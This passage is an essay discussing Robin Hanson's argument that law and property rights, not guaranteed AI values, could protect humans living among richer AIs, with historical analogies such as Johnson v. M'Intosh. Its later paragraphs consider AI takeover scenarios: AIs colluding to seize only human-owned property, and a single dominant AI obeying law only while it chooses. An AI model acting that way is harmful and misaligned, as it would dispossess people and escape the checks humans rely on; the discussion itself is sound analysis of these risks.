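Another of his posts, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive among much richer neighbours. Hanson admits that the rich might outbid them for scarce things, such as a house with a sea view. But farmland and energy could become scarce too. If food prices then rose faster than their investments, people living on their savings would starve without anyone breaking the law.

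Hanson also prefers law to attempts to guarantee an AI's values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI's values would stay benign, along with those of any systems it built. Hanson thinks it would be easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties, under legally enforced contracts. Such contracts work among people because courts will enforce them for someone too old or weak to do so. Humans would need the AIs to keep such courts running.

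Humans already live much as Hanson imagines the robots living. Billions of them compete while mostly obeying laws that keep the peace among them. Those laws didn't protect apes until people decided to extend them to apes. Hanson explains this by saying that wild animals "aren't law abiding" and make poor partners. Humans can own property, sign contracts and go to court, so they would have a much better claim than apes to being included in the robots' laws.

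But the ability to bargain and resist has not always been enough. Native American nations traded with settlers, signed treaties and fought wars. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court ruled that they could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers. The ruling helped settle ownership disputes between settlers and left the government as the only lawful buyer. A law can thus reduce conflict among stronger parties while helping them take property from weaker ones. The government later broke many of its treaties, often after the nations had become too weak to retaliate.

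Human property would be safer if it were hard to separate from the property of AIs. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and lent each other money, seizing the humans' shares might alarm every other owner. This protection would be weaker if AIs could easily tell human owners from AI owners and agree to seize only human property, because each AI could then take part without fearing that it would be next.

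In a comment on *Prefer Law to Values*, a reader objects that people mainly fear a single AI or group of AIs seizing all the power. The reader thinks many competing AIs might restrain one another, but only if the law could effectively prevent power from becoming centralised and the AIs were fairly evenly matched. An AI that could defeat all the others together would obey the law only for as long as it wanted to.
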